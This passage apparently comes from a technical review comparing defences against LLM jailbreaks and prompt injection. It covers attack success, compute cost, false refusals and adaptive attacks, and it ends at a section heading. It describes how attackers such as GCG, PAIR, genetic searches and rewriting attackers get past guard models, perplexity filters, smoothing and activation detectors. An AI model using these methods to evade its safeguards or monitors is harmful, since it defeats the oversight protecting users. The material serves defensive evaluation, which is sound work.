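SmoothLLM missed 15.3% of the GCG prompts but 70.9% of the PAIR prompts. The lower figure fits the brittleness of GCG strings, whereas PAIR writes ordinary sentences, which mostly still work with a few wrong characters. Testing only on GCG would make SmoothLLM, RA-LLM, the perplexity filter and Bergeron look better than they do over all nine attacks. They let through between 4.0% and 15.3% of the GCG prompts, but their averages over the nine attacks range from 29.1% to 65.2%.

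The perplexity filter caught nearly all of the AutoDAN and GPTFuzz prompts, even though they are readable text, but missed nearly all of those from PAIR and TAP. This may be because template-based prompts are long, and a filter that scores a prompt in short chunks has more chances to find a strange chunk in a long one. The same sensitivity would help explain why it blocked a quarter of the harmless prompts.

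The averages also depend on how much each attack counts. Xu and colleagues weight all nine attacks equally, so 30 DeepInception prompts count as much as 13,161 template prompts. If every prompt counts equally, LLM Guard's passing rate on Vicuna falls from 63.5% to 33.0%, which moves it from fourth place to second. Bergeron stays first at 28.4%. An operator would do better to weight the attacks by how often it expects to face them.

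Bergeron also had the lowest average on the other two models.

| Defence | Llama 2: jailbreaks missed | Llama 2: harmless prompts let through | GPT-3.5: jailbreaks missed | GPT-3.5: harmless prompts let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergeron | 10.8% | 98.5% | 16.9% | 98.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 33.9% | 93.8% | 64.6% | 94.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 34.8% | 69.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| RA-LLM | 38.1% | 88.4% | 48.0% | 83.4% |
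| LLM Guard | 48.5% | 99.1% | 64.5% | 98.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 81.7% | 99.6% | 92.6% | 99.9% |

RA-LLM blocked far more harmless prompts here than in its inventors' tests, where Vicuna answered 98.7% of them. Xu and colleagues report the same count on Vicuna for RA-LLM and the perplexity filter, 608 of 805, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Limits of the 2024 ranking

Xu and colleagues also ranked the three families by how many kinds of attack they can handle, with auxiliary-model verification first, self-processing second and input permutation last. But they ran no self-processing defence, so they placed that family by judgement rather than measurement. The ranking also doesn't show the large differences within a family. On Vicuna, the auxiliary checkers other than Aegis had average passing rates from 29.1% to 89.9%, and both input-permutation defences fell within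 that range.

Every prompt in the test had already jailbroken the undefended model, and nobody then adapted the prompts to the defence. The passing rates therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists.

This way of choosing prompts can also make a defence look better than it is, because a model's answers vary from run to run. A prompt that works one time in five can enter the test after a single success, and would probably fail if sent again. SmoothLLM, RA-LLM and Bergeron all make the target model answer again, so some of the attacks they appear to stop may have failed anyway. The results for the Parameters attack fit this explanation. Those three defences missed 8% to 19% of its prompts on Vicuna, while the three that only screen text missed 91% to 99%. Alternatively, the defences may have run with normal sampling settings, which would have removed the attack. A second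 undefended run would have helped to separate these effects from real protection.

The Llama 2 averages contain a smaller error. DeepInception never succeeded on Llama 2, so there were no prompts to test, but the averages include 0 out of 0 as a passing rate of 0%. Leaving that attack out raises SmoothLLM's average from 33.9% to 38.1% and Bergeron's from 10.8% to 12.2%. Every other average rises by the same proportion, so the order doesn't change.

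The classifier that judged which answers were harmful may have been less accurate than the 92% Xu and colleagues reported. When Luo and Han labelled 500 answers by hand, the same classifier agreed with them on 71% of those from undefended models and 75% of those from defended ones. They deliberately included difficult cases, so these figures are probably too low for typical answers. Still, some of the attacks counted as successful in the 2024 test may have failed.

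All three target models date from 2023 and have long been superseded. Their age matters most for defences that rely on the target's own refusals. SmoothLLM, for example, missed nearly twice as many jailbreaks on Vicuna as on Llama 2, which had more thorough safety training.

### How trained guards compare with filters and random changes

The Security-Efficiency-Utility study by Wang and colleagues compares defences on attack success, compute use and false refusals. It runs nine attacks on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B and uses GPT-4o as the judge. Three of the attacks, including TAP and X-Teaming, revise their prompts in response to what the guarded system does, which partly makes up for the lack of adaptive attacks in the 2024 test. X-Teaming also spreads its attack over several messages. The table shows attack success rates when the guard models check only the prompt.

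| Defence | GCG on Vicuna | AutoDAN on Vicuna | Jailbreaks collected online, on Vicuna | X-Teaming on Vicuna | Average of nine, Vicuna | Average of nine, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 66% | 47.4% | 96% | 62.3% | 23.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 3% | 66% | 47.4% | 99% | 57.0% | 23.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 14% | 52% | 40.2% | 98% | 53.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama Guard | 37% | 46% | 19.4% | 97% | 50.6% | 22.7% |
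| Prompt Guard | 2% | 24% | 0% | 98% | 34.3% | 16.3% |
| WildGuard | 1% | 1% | 0.7% | 92% | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 2% | 0% | 94% | 15.6% | 13.5% |

(The paper gives the undefended average on Vicuna as 64.9%, but its nine figures average 62.3%.)

These results confirm that the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM work mainly against GCG. They contradict the 2024 finding that a perplexity filter also catches AutoDAN, since the filter tested here let through every AutoDAN prompt. Wang and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of plain harmful requests. Two perplexity filters can therefore behave very differently.

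The larger change is in guard models. In the 2024 test, the ready-made checkers either missed most jailbreaks or, like Aegis, blocked almost everything. WildGuard and GuardReasoner cut average attack success on Vicuna by more than two thirds. The original Llama Guard, whose training data did not focus on jailbreaks, reduced it much less. None of them did much against X-Teaming.

ActorAttack, another attack that uses several messages, accounts for the whole increase in Llama 3's average attack success rate with SmoothLLM. It succeeded 22.7% of the time without a defence and 89.3% with SmoothLLM. Random typing errors are unlikely to have such a large effect, so the test may have handled or scored these conversations differently. Without ActorAttack, Llama 3's average is nearly the same undefended (23.8%) and with SmoothLLM (23.0%), while Vicuna's falls from 67.1% to 49.4% with SmoothLLM.

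TAP's results show how noisy the revising attacks can be. The perplexity filter blocked none of TAP's prompts on Vicuna, so it can't have affected the results, yet TAP's success rate was 53% without the filter and 83% with it. Other differences of that size on TAP may also be noise rather than an effect of the defence.

Luo and Han reached a similar ranking in 2026 with a stricter measure. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences and chose five attacks to represent the rest. Query budgets ranged from 5 to 80 per goal, and an attack counted as successful if any one query worked. They measured attack success on Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5, partly because attacks on these models succeed often enough to show differences between defences. They measured answer quality on Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

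| Defence | Parameters in the added model | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, on prompts | 7 billion | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| WildGuard, on answers | 7 billion | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, on prompts | 20 billion | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| GuardReasoner, on answers | 8 billion | 67.2% | −8.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, on answers | 8 billion | 67.0% | −4.1% |
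| Prompt Guard 2, on prompts | 86 million | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 7 billion | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Self-reminder | None | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, on answers | 8 billion | 15.8% | −7.4% |
| Example refusals added to the prompt | None | 12.1% | −1.5% |

The perplexity filter's 19.2% comes almost entirely from one of the five attacks, DSN, which uses gradient-based strings. The filter cut DSN's success on Vicuna from 93% to 1% but did nothing useful against the other four. Prompt Guard 2 did surprisingly well for a model with about 1% of WildGuard's parameters. It blocked two of the attacks completely and barely reduced answer quality, but it had no effect on ReNeLLM, in which a language model rewrites each request and hides it inside another task.

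Luo and Han did not test SmoothLLM against the attacks because they kept only the four prompt-altering defences that best preserved answer quality. The worst of those four lost 16.3%, so SmoothLLM must have lost at least that much.

None of the four later comparisons includes Bergeron or RA-LLM, so Bergeron, which ranked first in 2024, has never been tested against WildGuard or GuardReasoner on the same prompts.

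### How self-checks and rewritten prompts compare

Xu and colleagues did not test the self-reminder. Luo and Han did, and it cut attack success by only 18.1%, partly because their measure allows repeated attempts. SequentialBreak, a template attack that places the request among harmless ones, succeeded on 51.7% of goals per run against Vicuna, and the reminder reduced this to 31.3%. But within the full budget of 36 queries, the attack succeeded on 100% of goals without the reminder and 96% with it. The reminder slows attackers down, but those who can keep trying will usually succeed. It worked much better against DSN on GPT-3.5, where it reduced success within the budget from 94% to 3%.

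Shang and Wei tested one defence from each family: goal prioritisation for self-processing, Llama Guard 3 for auxiliary-model verification and SmoothLLM for input permutation. They ran four attacks with 500 samples each on ten models, from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4 Turbo. To compare models that start with different attack success rates, they calculated

$$PE = \frac{ASR_N - ASR_P}{ASR_N}$$

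where ASR_N is the attack success rate with no protection and ASR_P is the rate with the defence. A PE of 1 means that the defence stopped every attack that would have worked, and a negative PE means that it made things worse.

No family did best in every test. Goal prioritisation and SmoothLLM both cut the success rate of an attack that uses encoded text to below 5%. SmoothLLM's result fits its design, since changing characters in encoded text probably makes it unreadable. However, SmoothLLM's PE was negative against ReNeLLM on GPT-4 Turbo. Model size made no difference to SmoothLLM, but goal prioritisation did better on the larger model in six of eight comparisons within the Llama family, perhaps because larger models follow the added instructions more reliably.

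*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covered far more models, testing 49 with 19 attacks and nine defences. The defences typically reduced attack success by a third to a half, and small open models gained the most. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had attack success rates below 3% with no added defence, which leaves little room for a defence to help.

Their ranking differs from the 2024 one in two ways. Self-examination was among the strongest defences but made answers noticeably worse. Paraphrasing and semantic smoothing also did very well, which contradicts the idea that input permutation helps only against gradient-based attacks. Shen and colleagues consider paraphrasing a practical compromise between protection, cost and answer quality.

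Both findings need some caution. Shen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B wherever a defence needed a helper model. If they also used it as the reviewer in self-examination, then for nearly all 49 targets the defence was really auxiliary-model verification. They also counted an attack as successful only if their judge gave the answer 10 out of 10 for fully carrying out the harmful request. An answer to a paraphrased request may be vaguer or slightly off the point, so it could miss the top score and still be harmful.

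Their results depended heavily on the choice of judge. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases gave much higher attack success rates than judges based on language models. Its agreement with them was between 0.07 and 0.13 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Attack success rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same attack and model. Rankings within a study are safer to compare, although the judge can affect those too.

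### What one request costs

Xu and colleagues ranked input permutation as the family that needs the most compute, followed by auxiliary-model verification and then self-processing, but gave no timings. Shang and Wei give the same order for their three defences. Goal prioritisation adds a fixed amount of text and no model calls, Llama Guard adds one call, and SmoothLLM adds one for every extra copy of the prompt. Counting calls can mislead, though, because a small model writing one word uses much less compute than a large model writing a page.

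This example assumes a harmless 500-token request, a 500-token answer, a target with 70 billion parameters and a guard with 7 billion. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the guard uses about a tenth as much computation per token as the target. Each check adds 50 tokens of instructions and a one-token verdict.

Without a defence, the target processes 1,000 tokens. For a self-review, it reads the 500-token answer and the 50-token question, then writes a one-token verdict. That is 551 more tokens, or 55% more computation.

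The guard first reads the prompt, then reads the prompt and answer together. With instructions and verdicts, it processes

$$551 + 1{,}051 = 1{,}602$$

tokens, which cost as much as about 160 tokens in the target. The guard therefore adds 16%. If it blocks a request at the first check, it costs the equivalent of 55 target tokens and saves the target's 1,000.

With ten altered copies of the prompt, the target reads and answers ten times, using 10,000 tokens, or ten times the undefended total. Checking the answers against a list of refusal phrases adds almost no computation. If the guard checked them instead, reading each one with its prompt, the total would rise to about 11 times the undefended total.

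To estimate delay, we assume that the target model reads 5,000 tokens per second and writes 50 per second. Reading is faster because the model can process input tokens in parallel. We also assume that the guard model is ten times as fast at both.

| Defence | Extra model calls | Computation, relative to no defence | Time until the answer is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 10.1 seconds |
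| Self-reminder of 50 tokens | 0 | 1.05 | 10.1 seconds |
| Self-review of the answer | 1 | 1.55 | 10.2 seconds |
| Guard on the prompt, then on both | 2 | 1.16 | 10.1 seconds |
| Ten altered copies, run together | 9 | 10 | 11 seconds |
| RA-LLM with 20 shortened copies | 20 | 8.2 | 11.7 seconds |

The self-review uses more computation than the guard, even though it makes fewer calls. The target's size reverses the usual order for those two families. With these numbers, the guard uses less computation whenever the target is more than about 2.9 times as large as the guard. Operators of large models can reduce the guard's computation much further with the cascades and probes described earlier.

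Completion time understates the delay a user notices. An undefended chat service can show the first word after about 0.1 seconds, but a system that waits for a self-review or a vote shows nothing for 10 or 11 seconds. If the operator runs the ten copies for the vote one after another, the user would wait 101 seconds. A guard that reads only the prompt barely delays the first word. One that reads the finished answer delays it as long as a self-review does, unless the guard checks the text as it streams.

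The comparison can also change with token prices. If a provider charges five times as much for each output token as for each input token, a self-review adds only 19% to the bill, because it generates almost no output. RA-LLM costs about 3.7 times as much as no defence, instead of 8.2 times, because it generates only the first ten tokens of each extra answer. SmoothLLM still costs ten times as much as no defence.

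Measured token use broadly agrees with this arithmetic. Shen and colleagues found that smoothing used up to five times as many tokens as no defence. Short refusals could explain why the figure isn't higher. If all ten copies in the example got 20-token refusals, the total would be 5,200 tokens, or 5.2 times as many as answering without the defence. Smoothing therefore uses fewer tokens when it blocks an attack than in ordinary use, and most of the tokens go to harmless requests that get ten full answers.

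Most of the defences in the study by Wang and colleagues added no more than about half a second of delay. The main exceptions were GuardReasoner, which reasons before it gives a verdict, and GradientCuff, which uses the target's gradients. A guard that reasons at length loses much of the advantage of being small. When Luo and Han used Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard together to check answers, the delay was 0.13 seconds, and adding GuardReasoner raised it to 1.85 seconds. A self-reminder made responses 0.51 seconds faster, probably because it shortened them.

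The three families rank differently on memory. A self-review uses the model that is already loaded. A guard with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the target model in the example takes 140. Wang and colleagues measured no extra memory for SmoothLLM, which needs no second model. But an operator who runs ten copies of a prompt at once has to store intermediate results for all ten, so each machine can serve fewer users.

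### Why RAIN breaks the usual cost order

Xu and colleagues left RAIN out because it took too long, although it belongs to the family they ranked as adding the least overhead. RAIN checks many possible versions of each short stretch of an answer, so the number of checks grows with the answer's length, whereas a self-review checks an answer only once.

Suppose RAIN divides the 500-token answer into 50 stretches of ten tokens and needs three rounds for each. In a simplified version, each round writes one new continuation and asks the target twice whether the text is harmful. The target then writes 1,500 tokens instead of 500, which takes 30 seconds, and answers 300 questions. If it keeps its earlier calculations in memory, it reads about 60 new tokens and writes one for each question, which takes about 10 seconds in total. The answer therefore takes about 40 seconds instead of 10, close to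 the fourfold slowdown that Li and colleagues measured.

The computation grows even more than the delay. The target processes about 20,000 tokens, which is 20 times as many as without a defence and twice as many as with ten altered copies. If the software rereads the whole conversation for every question, the total exceeds 200 times the undefended amount. An inefficient implementation could therefore make RAIN impractical, even though its inventors found it tolerable.

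More hardware doesn't help RAIN as much as it helps SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM's ten copies are independent, so ten machines can process them at the same time. But RAIN uses the scores from one round to select what to try in the next, and it has to settle each stretch of text before starting another.

Reasoning models can also change how the defences rank by overhead. If the target writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about its safety policy before the 500-token answer, it uses three times the computation and takes 40 seconds longer. The reasoning may also improve the answer, so not all of this overhead is due to the defence.

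### False refusals and weaker answers

A defence that needs little computation can still frustrate users by refusing harmless requests. In the 2024 test, false refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 0.4% for OpenAI's moderation service, 1.4% to 1.9% for Bergeron, 6% to 11% for SmoothLLM, 12% to 24% for RA-LLM and 24% to 31% for the perplexity filter. Bergeron's rate was low because it advises instead of blocking, and this low rate was the other reason it ranked first.

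Defences produce more false refusals when harmless prompts look harmful. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 such prompts from OR-Bench. One version of SelfDefend, which runs a second model beside the target, blocked 22.1% of them. WildGuard blocked more than 10% when it read only the prompt and less than 5% when it also read the answer. The answer often shows that a worrying question was innocent, so waiting for it has some benefit.

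The perplexity filter had the lowest false refusal rate in that comparison, whereas in 2024 only Aegis had a higher rate. Two likely reasons are the threshold and the plain wording of OR-Bench's questions, which a perplexity filter rarely flags, whatever their topic.

OpenAI's moderation service let through more than 99% of the AlpacaEval prompts in 2024. But when Luo and Han used it to check answers to these prompts, quality fell by 16.6%, the largest loss among the five output guards. OpenAI may have changed the service between the two tests, or it may flag answers more readily than prompts. An operator who relies on an outside service needs to repeat such tests from time to time.

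Defences that alter the prompt or replace the answer can also make an answer worse without refusing. Shen and colleagues found losses of up to 25%, and stronger defences tended to cause larger losses. In the 2024 test, Vicuna's quality score was 4.78 with Bergeron, 2.24 with SmoothLLM and 0.75 with RA-LLM. Xu and colleagues call the variation between the three defences minor, although Bergeron's score on Vicuna is more than six times RA-LLM's. On GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM scored highest at 9.13, followed by Bergeron at 8.01 and RA-LLM at 7.89. Xu and colleagues give no scores for the undefended models, so the results can be used to rank the defences but not to work out how much quality each one lost.

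## Testing a defence against attackers who know it

People or programs developed most of the prompts in the comparisons so far by attacking a model with no added defence. A low success rate for these prompts shows that the defence disrupts those particular prompts, but a real attacker can test new ones against the whole system, including its defence, and keep those that succeed.

Stored attacks can fail even against a model with no added defence. Nasr and colleagues tried a standard stored attack on GPT-5 Mini alone, and it never succeeded, but a search that revised its attempts after each response succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Testing a useless defence on this model with the stored attack would therefore have given an attack success rate of 0%, making the defence look perfect.

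An attacker who knows the defence can still resend the stored prompts, so a test with those prompts gives only a lower limit on what that attacker can achieve. An adaptive test gives a higher, more useful limit, but it can't prove that nobody will do better.

Earlier work on image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture can fool, had already shown why defences need testing against attackers who know them. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. An attacker could fool a classifier and the detector guarding it at the same time. Training a classifier on a fixed set of attacks didn't help against new ones. Training gave real protection only when developers kept generating attacks against the model as it changed, and then only against the kinds of attack they used. Programs that needed little computing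 power found attacks on image classifiers better than people could, but people were still often better at attacking language models in 2025. Anthropic's automated system Anvil has since outdone the company's human testers.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each of 12 defences. One attack was a search in which a language model proposed changes to earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. Another used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on its own results, over 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. They used a gradient-based attack on only one defence, because they consider such attacks unreliable on language models. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

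The defences are unevenly spread across the three families. Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO count as self-processing because they add text to the target's prompt. Spotlighting marks off the text that the model should treat as data, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds defensive wording found by optimisation. Five defences use a separate detector: Protect AI, PIGuard, Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor and Data Sentinel. MELON is the closest to input permutation because it runs the target again with a changed prompt and compares the two runs, but the change isn't random. The remaining three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, retrain the target, so they fall outside the three families.

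The set therefore includes no smoothing defence and no self-review of a finished answer. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, where the attacker is an outsider rather than the user. The table shows results for the defences tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Stored attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
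|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, and the gradient-based attack on 96%. Data Sentinel failed in every trial. The retrained models did no better. The attacks succeeded in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with 5% for the stored attack.

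The detectors did somewhat better than the added instructions, but PIGuard, the strongest, also cut the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompts offer no improvement over an undefended model. That fits their results for every model except GPT-5 Mini, on which spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The search varies a lot between runs, so the test would need repeating to show whether spotlighting really protected the model.

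People and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because it pools many participants' attempts but counts only one run of the search. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, succeeding in 75%, and two did worse. The organisers didn't tell participants that a defence might be in place, so the participants who succeeded did so without studying the defences.

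### Jailbreaks against all three families

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested defences from each family on Vicuna, using the same 100 harmful requests and attackers that knew which defence they faced. One attacker was a genetic search that recombined stock sentences and tried about 720 candidates per request. The other was a language model that rewrote its attack prompt based on the reply and tried about 24 candidates per request. For comparison, they tried one stored string, unchanged, on every request.

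| Defence | Stored string | Genetic search | Model rewriting its prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 13% | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Guard model, 8 billion parameters | 0% | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Vote over four altered copies | 5% | 65% | 19% | 20% |

All four defences looked useful against the stored string. Against the genetic search, the instruction and the perplexity filter made almost no difference, the vote helped a little, and only the guard model remained effective. But the guard model gave almost no protection against the rewriting attacker, even though that attacker had about a thirtieth of the search budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard detects recombined stock sentences as a jailbreak, whereas the rewriting attacker changes the request until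 it looks harmless.

The added instruction showed the opposite pattern. It was useless against the genetic search but cut the rewriting attacker's success rate from 22% to 7%. Someone who ran only one of these adaptive attacks would choose the wrong defence for the other. Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't by itself make the test thorough, because an attacker can know about the defence and still use a method badly suited to beating it.

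### Overcoming one model's judgement

When a defence consists of added instructions, the attacker only has to find a wording that the target follows despite them. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested how hard that is in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. Their attacker was a small language model that didn't know which defence was in place, but it could read the replies and had ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The layered defence in the table combines spotlighting and a self-reminder with a final step in which the target reviews its own finished answer.

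| Defence | Qwen 2.5, fixed prompts | Qwen 2.5, ten attempts | Llama 3.1, fixed prompts | Llama 3.1, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the fixed prompts show no clear difference between the self-reminder and spotlighting, but after ten attempts spotlighting fails almost twice as often. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can more easily persuade a model to stop treating text as data than to abandon a safety obligation. However, the self-reminder also caused more false refusals on Llama, raising them from 8.0% to 22.8%, while spotlighting raised them to 13.6%.

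Most of the attacker's gain came from trying again. In a repeat with 100 requests on Qwen, Bayoumi and colleagues hid the replies and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. It still beat the layered defence on 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies. Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

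$$1 - (1-0.097)^{10} \approx 64\%$$

The actual figure of 45% is lower because some requests are much harder than others. Even so, a defence that stops nine out of ten attempts may stop only about half of the people who keep trying.

A self-review makes the attacker get past the same model twice. Against the fixed prompts, the review cut the attack success rate from 18.3% to 9.7% on Qwen, but only from 6.0% to 4.0% on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues didn't measure the review's separate effect against the adaptive attacker. In the tests by Brown and colleagues described earlier, between 49% and 67% of attacks aimed directly at a self-reviewer succeeded on Vicuna.

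Defences that read the target's internal activations also depend on a single model, and an attacker with a copy of it can optimise against the same signals. The inventors of one such defence, JBShield, reported a 0% attack success rate even against a version of GCG they had modified to evade it, but that test was too weak. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that simple modifications didn't get past the defence consistently, but a more carefully designed attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the most successful one.

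*SelfGrader* is a possible exception. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the target grade each prompt from 0 to 100 and use the probability it assigns to each score, instead of reading a one-word verdict. In their test with an attack that searches for ways past the guardrail, no prompts passed SelfGrader, while 47% passed Llama Guard. The result is encouraging, but the inventors ran the test themselves. They also describe the attack as a search for text that produces an "allowed" verdict, so it may work better against guards that answer in words than against one that calculates a score.

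### Overcoming two different models at once

To defeat a guard model, an attacker needs only one prompt that gets past the guard and jailbreaks the target. Suppose that half of an attacker's prompts would jailbreak the target without a guard, and that the guard passes 5% of all the prompts. If the two are independent, 2.5% of the prompts do both. In a test with stored attacks, the system would stop 97.5% of them, but an attacker who keeps trying would succeed after about 40 attempts on average.

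The attacker's two goals can also conflict, which makes the task harder. A request disguised well enough to get past the guard may also hide its purpose from the target, which may then give a harmless or vague answer. Attackers still seem able to find a balance. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the rewriting attacker got past the guard in 55 cases where the genetic search had failed, and the reverse happened in only six.

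Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, express the combined result as

$$\text{evasion success rate} = \text{ASR} \times (1-\text{TPR})$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector catches. Against HiddenDetect, which reads the target's activations, their adaptive attack had an ASR of 81% on Llama 2 and an evasion success rate of 78%, so the detector caught only about 4% of attacks. The formula is exact only if the detector is equally likely to catch working and failed jailbreaks. If it mostly catches clumsy attempts that would have failed anyway, the formula makes the system look safer than it is. Testers can avoid this by counting the attacks that both pass the detector and get a harmful answer.

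Checkers that aren't language models can fail in this way too. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested a prompt-injection detector that borrows a method for comparing biological sequences. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of the 20 from an attacker who knew how it scored word substitutions. The sample is tiny, but it is enough to show that the detection rate collapsed, because a detector that still caught 17% of such attacks would miss 20 in a row only about 2% of the time.

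### Overcoming a random change

The attacker can't predict which characters SmoothLLM will change in a given copy of the prompt, but someone who knows the defence knows what kind of changes it makes and can look for wording that survives most of them. Because SmoothLLM decides by majority vote, raising the share of altered copies that still jailbreak the model from 40% to 60% raises an attack's chance of succeeding in a vote of ten from about 17% to 63%.

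In most published tests of smoothing, adaptation helped the attacker less than this. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GCG strings optimised against SmoothLLM with ten copies were no stronger than ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues compared stored PAIR prompts with PAIR attacks aimed at each defended system.

| Defence | Vicuna, stored | Vicuna, adaptive | GPT-3.5, stored | GPT-3.5, adaptive |
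|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 34% | 40% |
| Semantic smoothing, chosen changes | 22% | 28% | 24% | 22% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, chosen changes | 20% | 22% | 12% | 16% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 12% | 8% | 10% |

All the PAIR figures are even numbers, which suggests that each test used 50 requests and that each request counts for two percentage points. Most of the differences are therefore only a few requests. On GPT-3.5, the attack's success rate against semantic smoothing fell when the attacker adapted. A capable attacker would never do worse by adapting, because they could still use the stored prompts, so the fall must reflect chance or a weak search.

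Lin and colleagues limited the adaptive test to black-box attacks because GCG needs to calculate gradients through the defence, which their method doesn't allow. An attacker can still adapt without gradients by testing candidate prompts on many altered copies. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this and found that adaptation weakened the vote's protection but didn't remove it. The vote cut the attack success rate from 76% to 54% on prompts found by searching against undefended Vicuna, and from 74% to 60% on prompts found by searching against the vote itself.

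The result on Llama 2 was more worrying, with the search succeeding on about 15% of requests against the bare model and 50% against the vote. Most of the gap probably came from a stronger attack rather than from the vote itself. Searching for prompts that survive random changes had produced prompts that were more effective in general, and 42% of them also worked on the bare model in the run that tested this. Comparing only the two success rates would have made it seem that the defence more than tripled the risk.

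Smoothing may therefore weaken less than a perplexity filter when attackers adapt, but it also gives less protection against fluent attacks from the start. None of these tests had people try to write prompts that survive the changes, which seems an obvious thing to try because ordinary language can be quite disordered and still make sense.

### Whether these tests are too harsh

One of defenders' two main replies to adaptive tests is that they give attackers advantages that a real service would not. Nasr and colleagues assumed plentiful computing power because they wanted to measure the defence, not the attacker's budget. They also gave their attack search each detector's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't see. Real services can also limit requests and suspend accounts. Luo and Han cited the cost of queries and the risk of detection as reasons for setting one query budget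 for each subcategory in their comparison.

The query counts weaken this reply. In scenarios where the search succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries without a defence, 14 with either of the prompting defences, and 46 with PIGuard. The attacker in the study by Bayoumi and colleagues had only ten attempts. A limit of 50 messages a day would have stopped few of these attacks, and hiding the reasons for a refusal would have helped little on Qwen.

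Suspending accounts could do more to stop attackers. Suppose a guard flags 80% of failed attempts and the operator suspends an account after five flags. An attacker then gets about six attempts per account, so an attack that takes 46 attempts needs eight accounts. That would discourage a casual user, though not someone with a supply of stolen or fake accounts. None of these tests included suspensions, so the real effect of suspensions is unknown. They are also less useful against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim.

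Attackers can avoid suspension by practising on their own copy of the system, if they can get one. When Bayoumi and colleagues tried each attack that had beaten a defended Qwen once on Llama with the same defence, only 7% worked. Practising on a different model may therefore be a poor substitute, which is some evidence for keeping the target and its defences private. But the GCG strings described at the start transferred much better between models, so an operator shouldn't count on attacks failing to transfer.

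The other reply is that a defence can be worthwhile if it makes attacks take more effort, even if some still succeed. Bayoumi and colleagues state this as their aim, and on Llama their layered defence cut the attack success rate after ten attempts from 47.7% to 11.7%. The strongest evidence comes from Derya and Sunar, who designed a replacement for JBShield that compares signals from several layers of the target model. Their best attack, made with full knowledge of this defence, succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that their detector still caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it.

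In both cases the inventors attacked their own defence, as JBShield's inventors had done, so the figures need confirmation from someone who wants to break it. An attack that takes many times longer can also still be quick. In the study by Bayoumi and colleagues, attacking one request took about four minutes on a consumer graphics card, and thirteen times that is less than an hour. If the attacker finds a universal jailbreak and shares it, later users need almost no effort until the operator repairs the defence. Making attacks harder helps most when each attack needs a fresh search, or when repairs are quick.

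### What a credible test reports

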